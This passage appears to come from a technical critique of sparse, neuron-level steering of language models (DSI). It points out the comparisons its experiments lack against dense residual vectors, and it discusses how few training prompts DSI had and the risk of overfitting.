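A sparse intervention could make up for its drawbacks by disturbing less of the model's other behaviour. Ernst and colleagues hope that neuron-level steering will be more precise, but on the 12 tasks they measured only whether the first token was right. They didn't apply one task's neurons to prompts that ask for something else, or check how steering affects the rest of a longer answer. AxBench does account for such damage in its ratings of fluency and instruction-following, but DSI only matched the dense methods on that benchmark.

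### The missing comparison

No experiment here trains an ordinary residual vector with the same prompts, objective and number of restarts as DSI, first at one layer and then at all layers. Limiting the number of nonzero entries in this vector would test the effect of sparsity alone. Comparing the sparse vector with an equally sparse set of head neurons would test whether neurons are the right unit to steer.

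Experiments should also vary the number of training prompts, because sparsity may help most when data are scarce. A dense vector in Llama 3.2 (3B) has 3,072 entries to fit at each layer, or 86,016 over all 28 layers, and DSI had only 100 prompts per task. Yang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the fall to 51% on their simplest tasks when they trained vectors at many layers and tokens at once. DSI's larger sets had at most 4,096 strengths to fit and showed no such fall.
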